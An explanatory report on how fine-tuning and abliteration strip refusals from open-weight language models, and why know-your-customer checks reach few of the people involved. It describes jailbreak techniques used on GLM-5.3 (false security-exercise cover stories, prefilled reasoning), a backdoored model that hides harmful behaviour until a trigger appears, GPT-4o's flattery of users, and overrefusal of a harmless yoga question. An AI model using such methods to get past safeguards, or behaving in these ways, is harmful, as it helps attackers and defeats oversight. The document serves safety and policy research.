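# Removing guardrails from open AI models by fine-tuning, and the limits of know-your-customer checks

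## Open models, guardrails and customer checks: the background

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers commonly train their models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence. Anyone who has the weights can remove that refusal by training the model a little further or by editing the weights directly. Researchers and companies have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to establish who their customers are, as one remedy for the misuse of AI. These checks depend on a company dealing with a customer, so they do not cover a person running a downloaded model at home.

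### Open and closed weights

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The finished weights encode what the model has learned, including grammar, programming and the tendency to decline certain requests, so anyone who has them has, for practical purposes, the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Someone who downloads finished weights pays none of that, though the largest models still need a lot of hardware to run.

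Developers offer different degrees of access to their models. Some let people use a model only through an app. Others also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and some of those let customers train a private version on the company's computers. All of these models are closed, because people can reach them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. In an open-weight release, the developer hands over the weights themselves. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the data and code used to train them.

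The practical differences are in who can see how a model is used and who can alter, withdraw or patch it.

Every request to a closed model passes through the company that serves it, which can log the request and look for patterns of abuse. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, noting that the developer cannot detect abuse or trace an incident to its source. The admission carries some weight because staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

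Altering a closed model requires the cooperation of its developer. If the developer offers training as a service, it can inspect what customers submit and decline the job, although researchers have got past safeguards through such services too. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can change any part of it without the developer's permission.

Closed and open-weight models differ most sharply in whether their developer can withdraw them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting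 site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which deters many casual users, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere.

When a company fixes a flaw in a closed model on its own servers, the fix reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and a user who likes the flaw will keep the old one. A company can also decide later to release a closed model's weights, but no one can recall them once they are public.

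Open weights let users run a model without a hosting firm, but many still run it in rented data centres or through a firm that hosts it for them. A hosting firm can monitor and refuse customers much as the developer of a closed model can.

Developers and users still have good reasons to want open release. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, which an API does not expose. Organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Security teams can run one on their own systems to look for flaws. The best open-weight models are also strong. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

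### Refusals inside the model, filters around it

Guardrails are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Whether a guardrail remains after someone downloads the model depends on where it is built. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline, which changes its weights, the same numbers that hold its other abilities. The developer of a closed model also adds safeguards outside the weights: a filter that screens each request, another that checks each answer before the user sees it, logs, and staff who investigate and close accounts.

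Anyone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals with it, but filters are separate programs. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a user running the model alone can leave it off, and Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools trivial. Published filters still prevent accidents, deter people with little skill, and give honest companies something to build on. They do not stop a determined user with their own hardware, for whom the trained refusals are the only remaining guardrail.

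Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It is routine and mostly benign. Developers use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language. The same process can teach a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. This takes little effort because developers add refusals late in training, on top of knowledge the model already has.

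Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, describes it as finding a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, and changing the weights so the model no longer produces it. The rest of the model stays roughly the same, though the edit can have side effects.

Either method yields a stripped model, one whose trained refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. If they are right, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model could help someone do without its refusals.

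### What cyber uplift measures

Cyber uplift is how much more a person can achieve in a cyberattack with a model than with the other means available. Measuring it requires a stated baseline, such as a search engine, existing hacking tools, or another AI model the attacker could use. For example, a model that clearly explains a well-known attack may give a beginner considerable uplift over a search engine but none over a rival model released six months earlier.

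The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which one group gets the model, another does not, and both attempt the same tasks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports one such trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked through cybersecurity challenges to test how AI access affects the abilities of attackers below expert level. They generally struggled even with AI help, and the uplift was not statistically significant. That result was soon out of date. A follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more broadly available than the language models of 2025 did, even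 to people without special expertise.

Trials of this kind capture what one person can do on a set task. Society also has to reckon with how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore defines a "volume uplift" as a ratio:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

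If AI doubles the number of people who attempt attacks and each makes three times as many attempts, volume uplift is six, even if no attack is more sophisticated than before. The same work separately addresses whether AI lets attackers who used to pick small victims go after larger, better-defended ones, but gives no simple formula for this.

Developers use the idea of uplift to set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's safety policy, which sets its limit for cyberattacks at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled person. The uplift must be enough to let that person find valuable new software flaws and automate the attacks that exploit them. Unlike many discussions of AI risk, the policy names a baseline, but it does not define how much uplift is material.

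Each strong model that somebody publishes also raises the baseline of what is "already available", so the next one looks like a small step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these steps can add up to a large increase in risk even when each release seemed acceptable. The argument that a new open-weight model adds little risk may therefore be correct about that model but still be a poor guide to policy on the series.

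Many studies of guardrail removal report a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. This measures how often a model complies, not how dangerous its answers are. A small model with its guardrails removed might answer every request with attack code that does not run. Its refusal rate would be zero, but it would give an attacker almost no help. A very capable model that declines 95 requests in 100 could still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one of the other five answers, and if the weights are public, the refusals may be removed within days. A fall in the refusal rate from 95 per cent to 2 per cent after fine-tuning therefore shows that the removal worked, but not that the model's answers would enable a beginner to break into a network.

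Refusal rates are even harder to interpret in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. An engineer who maintains a program, for example, routinely looks for its weak points. The test writer's judgement therefore partly determines which requests count as harmful.

### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from the fight against money laundering. In the United States, their legal basis is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989.

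A bank first identifies the customer. For a person, it collects a name, date of birth, address and official identification number. A company could be a front, so US banks must also identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of it and one individual who controls it.

The bank then verifies what the customer has told it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, lets banks use documents such as a passport or driving licence, or other methods such as comparing the details with independent sources or asking another bank for a reference. Since February 2026, US banks no longer have to repeat the check on a company's owners each time the company opens another account, but they must still repeat it when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information.

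The bank then assesses risk by asking what the account is for and how large and regular the payments will be. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) advises simpler checks for someone opening a small everyday account and closer scrutiny for, for example, a customer who plans regular large cross-border transfers. The answers also give the bank a picture of that customer's normal behaviour.

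The last step, monitoring and reporting, lasts as long as the customer relationship. The bank compares the customer's activity with what it expected, investigates departures and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. It should not open an account if it cannot verify the customer at the outset, and it should close the account or block access if doubts arise later that it cannot resolve.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US regulators left bank reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and most banks ignored them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller sums across days and accounts. Others hid behind shell companies.

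A bank has a continuing account with its customer, while a publisher of model weights does not. The customer has to come back to use the money, and each visit gives the bank another chance to notice something odd and act on it. A download is over in an hour or so. A publisher could ask for a passport first, and some developers do restrict downloads to approved users, but afterwards the publisher would have no transactions to monitor and no access to block. The passport would also reveal nothing about the next person to receive a copy. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customer checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of deployment all require the developer to control the point where users access the model, and that open release gives up this control.

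Egan and Heim make a similar distinction about computer hardware. A government cannot recall an AI chip once a company has exported it, but a cloud provider, which rents out computing power over the internet, can cut a customer off at any time. Published weights are like the exported chip because they cannot be recalled either.

### From release to use

Misuse of an open-weight model involves three steps. A developer releases the weights, usually through a hosting platform. Someone removes the model's refusals, and then someone uses the modified model. Different people can do the last two steps, because whoever removes the refusals can upload the result for others to download. Tse and colleagues stress that a skilled team does the difficult part once and ordinary users run what it publishes.

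Companies still deal with customers at several points. A platform hosts the model files. A fine-tuning service, which trains models on its own computers for paying clients, may remove the guardrails without knowing it. A cloud provider may rent out the machines that run a stripped model, and other firms host models and sell access to them. Developers of closed models also have account holders, some of whom want the same help with an attack that a stripped model would give. Tse and colleagues expect customer checks to shift towards the platforms and the firms that deploy models, now that the original developer is no longer involved.

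How much these companies can see depends heavily on the size of the model. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most individuals own, so a person who wants to run one will probably have to rent computing power from a provider and become its customer. If a model with its guardrails removed is small enough to run on a laptop, its user doesn't need to rent anything. The user deals only with the platform that supplied the file, or with no company at all if a friend shares a copy.

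## Why further training removes refusals

Developers add refusals late in training, after a model has learned about malware or burglary, so safety training mostly teaches it when to decline and leaves that knowledge in place.

The way refusals disappear supports this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on as few as ten harmful examples. The models then complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about malware and fraud from scratch. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), concludes that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

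### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning starts from a set of examples, each of which pairs a request x with the desired answer y. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make those answers as probable as possible:

choose θ to maximise the sum, over all examples, of log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to request x. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the quantity for one answer is itself a sum:

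log p_θ(y | x) = log p_θ(y₁ | x) + log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model fits the answers in the example set. Two versions of a model that fit them equally well therefore get the same loss, even if one still refuses to write malware and the other writes it when asked. Refusals survive only if the changes that fit the examples happen not to affect them.

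When the examples are themselves harmful, fine-tuning directly trains the model not to refuse, and the effect is strongest at the start of the answer. Suppose a model replying to a harmful request gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, but gives each later word of the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, given the words before it. Training tries to reduce a penalty of −log p for each word, which is about 4.6 for the first word and 0.1 for each later one, so most of the early correction goes into the first word.

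### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that real models behave much like this invented one. When they put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, 96.1 per cent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the version without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When they started each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell to 2.1 per cent. In ordinary text, instructions rarely follow such an opening, and the model had already learned that pattern.

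Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. The researchers compared the model's predictions with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The usual training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. When a model instead learns from scores on its own answers, those answers already open with a refusal, so training rarely affects how the model would continue after a harmful opening.

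Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples changed the same opening words most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9 per cent after six.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it intervened on the supposed cause. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective to penalise changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to only 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent under the ordinary objective. After fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations, the rate was 3.2 per cent instead of 23.4 per cent, and the model summarised almost as well. But whoever runs the training chooses the objective, so a person fine-tuning a downloaded model can leave this protection out.

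*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that standard safety training is shallow but shows that safety training can go deeper. It compares a standard method with one that presents the safety examples in stages. In all three models tested, staged training suppressed harmful wording over the whole answer about three times as strongly as the standard method, and the gain held well beyond the opening. Deeper refusals may still not survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to recover partway through a harmful answer. It kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless examples, but fine-tuning on harmful ones could still remove them.

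*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) corrects another part of the account. Long after the opening words of a harmful answer, the model still carries an internal signal that the content is harmful. The signal strengthens as the answer goes on but does little to stop it. Researchers can read the signal clearly at the special markers that open the model's turn, and much less clearly at the words of the answer itself.

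### A direction in the model's internal activity

The other explanation from 2024 concerns the model's internal activity before it writes anything. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, computed layer by layer. A direction is a pattern across these numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and appeared to control refusal.

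When researchers erased the refusal direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. Abliteration is based on this finding. The evidence is less direct for fine-tuning, because the experiments did not track how fine-tuning affects the direction. But if refusal depends on something so narrow, a small change to the weights could plausibly disable it.

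Later researchers still accept the practical result but have largely abandoned the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the direction that marks a request as harmful from the one that produces a refusal, and showed that an attack can suppress the second while the model keeps the first.

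Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also studied other kinds of refusal, such as declining requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions for 11 sets of requests using cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly distinct. Strengthening any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. After the safety direction was removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety, but those refusals would do little to hinder someone who wants help with an attack.

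The two explanations from 2024 are compatible, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly connect them in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. Just before the model wrote its first word, they measured how strongly each layer favoured refusing or complying. Before fine-tuning, the refusal signal was stronger in the late layers. Afterwards, it still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher.

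Refusals were easy to bring back after fine-tuning, as we would expect if fine-tuning overrides them without erasing them. Training on ten safety examples returned the rate of harmful answers to zero. Starting the model's answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6 per cent to 2.1 per cent with no further training, though in a version with much less safety training it only cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the recovery experiments, because the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of word, so copying it was nearly bound to work. All of these results come from models with seven or eight billion weights, and it is still unknown whether the largest models fail in the same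 way.

### Losing refusals by accident

The 2023 experiments were the first to show that harmless training could weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the kind that developers use to make a model more helpful. Harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent with one collection and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent with another. With the first collection, Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. These increases were much smaller than those from training on harmful examples, but nobody had been trying to cause them. The effect varied by category, and malware was consistently among the categories where refusals weakened most in both models.

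Cybersecurity training makes the problem worse because the training data is about attacks. *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), a University of Kent study, fine-tuned seven open-weight models on nearly 55,000 questions and answers that describe attacks without including working harmful code. It then tested the models against ten common weaknesses of AI applications, scoring each from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). After fine-tuning, every model scored lower on all ten. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that hijack the model. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.15. On the same test, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, fell from 0.85 to 0.20, and the smallest, Phi 3 Mini, fell from 0.88 to 0.40.

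This training is hard to call harmless, since the text explains how attacks work. The scores also measure security broadly, not refusal rates. In a second, more useful experiment, on Llama 3 8B alone, ElZemity and colleagues reworded the same material to include warnings, legal limits and defensive uses. On a separate set of tests, training on the original text had raised the model's failure rate on prompt injection from 8.6 to 63.2 per cent. With the reworded text, the rate was 4.5 per cent, lower than before any fine-tuning. Misinformation was the only category with somewhat worse results than in the untouched model. The technical content was much the same in both versions, so the topic alone cannot account for the damage.

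The loss of refusals also depends on how the training changes the weights. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after training on harmless examples.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
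|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

So a hundred harmless examples can severely weaken a model's refusals or leave them slightly stronger, depending on the fine-tuning method. The training that weakened refusals most also damaged the model's other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, but barely changed with LoRA. A competent engineer would notice a drop that size and probably discard the model. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests and its knowledge score was only about three points lower.

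### Why harmless examples do this

It isn't obvious that they should. A model has billions of weights, refusals seem to depend on a small part of them, and training on, say, arithmetic ought to miss that part almost entirely. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical reason why it doesn't. They grant that the first steps of training may avoid the directions in which refusals are sensitive. But the path of training curves, and under their conditions it curves into those directions. After training time t, the movement along them grows at least in proportion to γt², where γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path. The harm done is proportional to the square of that movement, multiplied by λ, the sensitivity of the refusals:

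loss of safety ≥ constant × λγ²t⁴

Under this bound, doubling the training time multiplies the minimum damage by 16, which would explain why refusals can seem to hold and then suddenly collapse. The result applies early in training, and its simplest version assumes the starting model meets its developer's safety aims perfectly, which no real model does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked this process in a real model, Qwen3-8B, while training it on 5,000 harmless examples. They worked out which way the weights move when a model trains on harmful material, then measured how far harmless training moved them the same way. The weights kept drifting in the harmful direction. A safety score that began at about 5 was still at 4 after most of the drift had happened, then dropped below 1. The theory also predicts a late collapse, but it doesn't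 predict the drift seen here, which was fastest at the start and then slowed. The two studies define the dangerous directions differently, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the mechanism unsettled.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because these resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer such requests teaches it to replace refusals with answers, as training on harmful examples does. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this can lead the model to answer harmful requests too. It did so only when the model was strongly inclined to refuse the training requests at the start and could not fit the examples by learning a superficial pattern in them.

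An AI judge scored the resulting answers for harmfulness from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one of three tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 after this training, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples. After training on ordinary harmless examples, it averaged 1.13. This last figure seems to contradict the large accidental losses of refusals that other researchers report. Much of the difference may be because *Safety Offset Learning* used LoRA, at least in its closely matched comparisons.

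A security firm whose model keeps refusing legitimate requests to analyse malware has good reason to train it to answer them. The training examples would be harmless, but they would teach the same change from refusing to answering that Wang and colleagues describe.

### What a fine-tuning service can and cannot screen

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can screen the training data first, but no content filter can reliably catch data that removes refusals, because some of that data contains nothing harmful. Better filters would help with the crudest cases. When Qi and colleagues tested 100 plainly harmful answers in 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21, while GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged them all. But another set of ten examples, with no toxic content, passed every filter they tried, and training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3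 per cent. A widely used filter also flagged none of the data in *Safety Offset Learning*.

A service could instead judge examples by their effect on the model. The drift study proposes a score that estimates how far each example would push the weights in the harmful direction. Such scores may well reduce the damage, but a good score would be weak evidence that training on the examples is safe. Guo and colleagues used two earlier methods to select the harmless examples that conflicted least with refusals. After full fine-tuning on those alone, Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests. In one case, the selected examples did more harm than randomly chosen ones.

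Services can also add safety examples to the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 per cent to around 20 per cent, still far above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Restoring refusals after the customer's training looks more promising, because Guo and colleagues needed so few examples to do it. However, it only helps if the customer wants the refusals back or never receives the weights.

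The remaining option is to test the finished model, which catches accidental losses whatever their cause. An honest customer would pass any identity check and could still end up with a weakened model, so a service that wants to catch such losses has to check the model as well as the customer. Testing is less reliable against someone who expects it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a hidden trigger. It gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of the ordinary test requests, and to 63.3 per cent when the same requests contained the trigger.

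## What removal costs and how complete it is

Researchers have removed the guardrails from some of the largest open-weight models for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of computing. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used under $200 and one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1 per cent on two tests. The model kept its general abilities. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) reports removing the refusals of that model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for under $500. Its forerunner, Kimi K2, has a trillion weights, so the price seems to have risen far more slowly than the size of the models.

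### What the price covers

More detailed figures exist for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August 2026. Researchers at Anthropic, a US company whose closed models compete with it, removed the model's guardrails for the study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for an hour) and cost roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on the study. A lower figure of $1,200 also circulates. It comes from a footnote in the study, which estimates that a team that had done the job before would need about 600 GPU-hours. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU-hour, so the second is lower only because an experienced team would need fewer hours.

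Neither figure includes wages or the cost of running the stripped model afterwards. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and if running it took eight GPUs at the same $2 an hour each, the bill would pass $4,400 in under twelve days. For a model this large, hardware is the continuing expense, while the refusals have to be removed only once. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

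Removal can also be quick. In a test with the AI safety group Alice, the *Financial Times* removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times' reprint of the account, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), also reports that the software's creator claimed to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models.

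The stripped Llama answered questions about poisons that the original had refused, and a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details. This is good evidence that removal has become easy for people without much expertise, but weak evidence about how complete the removal was. The newspaper did not report refusal rates, how many questions it asked, or whether the code worked.

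### Bypassing refusals and removing them

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. When the weights were left unchanged, a false cover story about a security exercise worked in 64 per cent of 50 attempts, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92 per cent. The 100 per cent figure is for a version whose weights the researchers had edited.

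The cover story failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model. Outside customers could not try the other two techniques on Claude, because Anthropic's API does not let them write the model's reasoning and Anthropic does not publish the weights. Part of the difference between the two models therefore comes from how people can access them, and would remain even if both had learned to refuse equally well.

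Editing a model's weights to remove its guardrails has an advantage even over prompts that bypass them 92 per cent of the time. A bypass has to work again in each new session, and the user has to know how to do it, while a model without guardrails doesn't need one.

Vonk reports that the edited GLM-5.3 still refused 2 to 12 per cent of requests on tests made up of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90 per cent before the edit. This is compatible with the perfect score in the simulation, which used different requests. Even a model that refuses 6 per cent of requests has about a one in twenty chance of making no refusals in 50 attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

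The refusal rate before removal also depends heavily on the tasks tested. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access.

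Refusals were already rare for that sort of work before the guardrails were removed. A fall in the refusal rate from over 90 per cent to 2 per cent on plainly criminal requests can therefore exaggerate how much removal changes for an attacker whose requests look like ordinary security research.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. At the United Nations in July, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a test of terrorist misuse of AI models. *Guardrails Under Test*, by the organisation's director, Hadley (2026), reports a pilot with 27 models and nearly 2,500 answers. Each conversation consisted of one question, with no attempt to get round a refusal. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. Counting refusals by the opening words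 alone would have given a refusal rate of 72 per cent.

Most of those models still had their guardrails. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when requests with the same technical content stated a research purpose instead of a harmful one. The pilot also included two stripped models that third parties had made and put online, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Hadley does not give the rates for their unmodified versions, so the pilot does not show how much of that compliance came from removing the guardrails. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation has listed.

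### The safety gap

A refusal rate leaves out what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, combine willingness and knowledge in one score:

usable dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right, and the compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the score of the model as released.

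Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.7 and complies with a tenth of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If removing the guardrails raises compliance to 0.95 and doesn't change accuracy, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, a gap of 0.595. A less knowledgeable model with an accuracy of 0.3 would reach only 0.285 with the same compliance.

To measure compliance on cybersecurity, the researchers asked 516 questions about attacks, all written by another AI model, and used an AI judge to decide whether each answer complied. They measured accuracy on a separate multiple-choice exam whose questions are harmless in themselves. They took whichever of the options A to D the model rated most probable, rather than waiting for it to reply, so they got an answer even from a model inclined to refuse.

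They then removed the guardrails from models in Meta's Llama 3 family by abliteration and, separately, by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. The table shows the models' cybersecurity results. The gaps are calculated from the published figures, using each modified model's own accuracy, which was within 0.02 of the original's.

| Llama model, by number of weights | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after abliteration | Compliance after fine-tuning | Gap, abliteration | Gap, fine-tuning |
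|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 8 billion | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 405 billion | 0.62 | 0.05 | no result | 0.87 | no result | 0.51 |

The gap widens with size, mainly because larger models contain more knowledge and partly because the smallest ones still refused more often. As released, all five models score below 0.07, so a developer who tested only those versions would see little difference in danger between a model that fits on a phone and one that needs a data centre. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that developers should also test their models with the safeguards removed.

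The score makes small models look better than they are, though. With four options to choose from, random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, and the smallest Llama's 0.36 is not far above that. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, the gap after fine-tuning is about 0.08 for the smallest model and 0.40 for the largest. The largest model's gap is then five times the smallest's, compared with about two and a half times in the unadjusted figures.

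The gap also widened with size in Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, though partly because the larger models refused more often before their guardrails were removed, so there were more refusals to remove. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, complied with 73 per cent of the cyber questions as released and 64 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful examples, so its gap was slightly negative. The largest, with 72 billion weights, complied with 21 per cent as released and 99 per cent after abliteration.

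The largest models can lose their refusals by accident, even when fine-tuned with LoRA, the cheaper method that did less damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples with safe answers, many of them refusals, and its compliance with the cyber questions still rose from 5 to 71 per cent.

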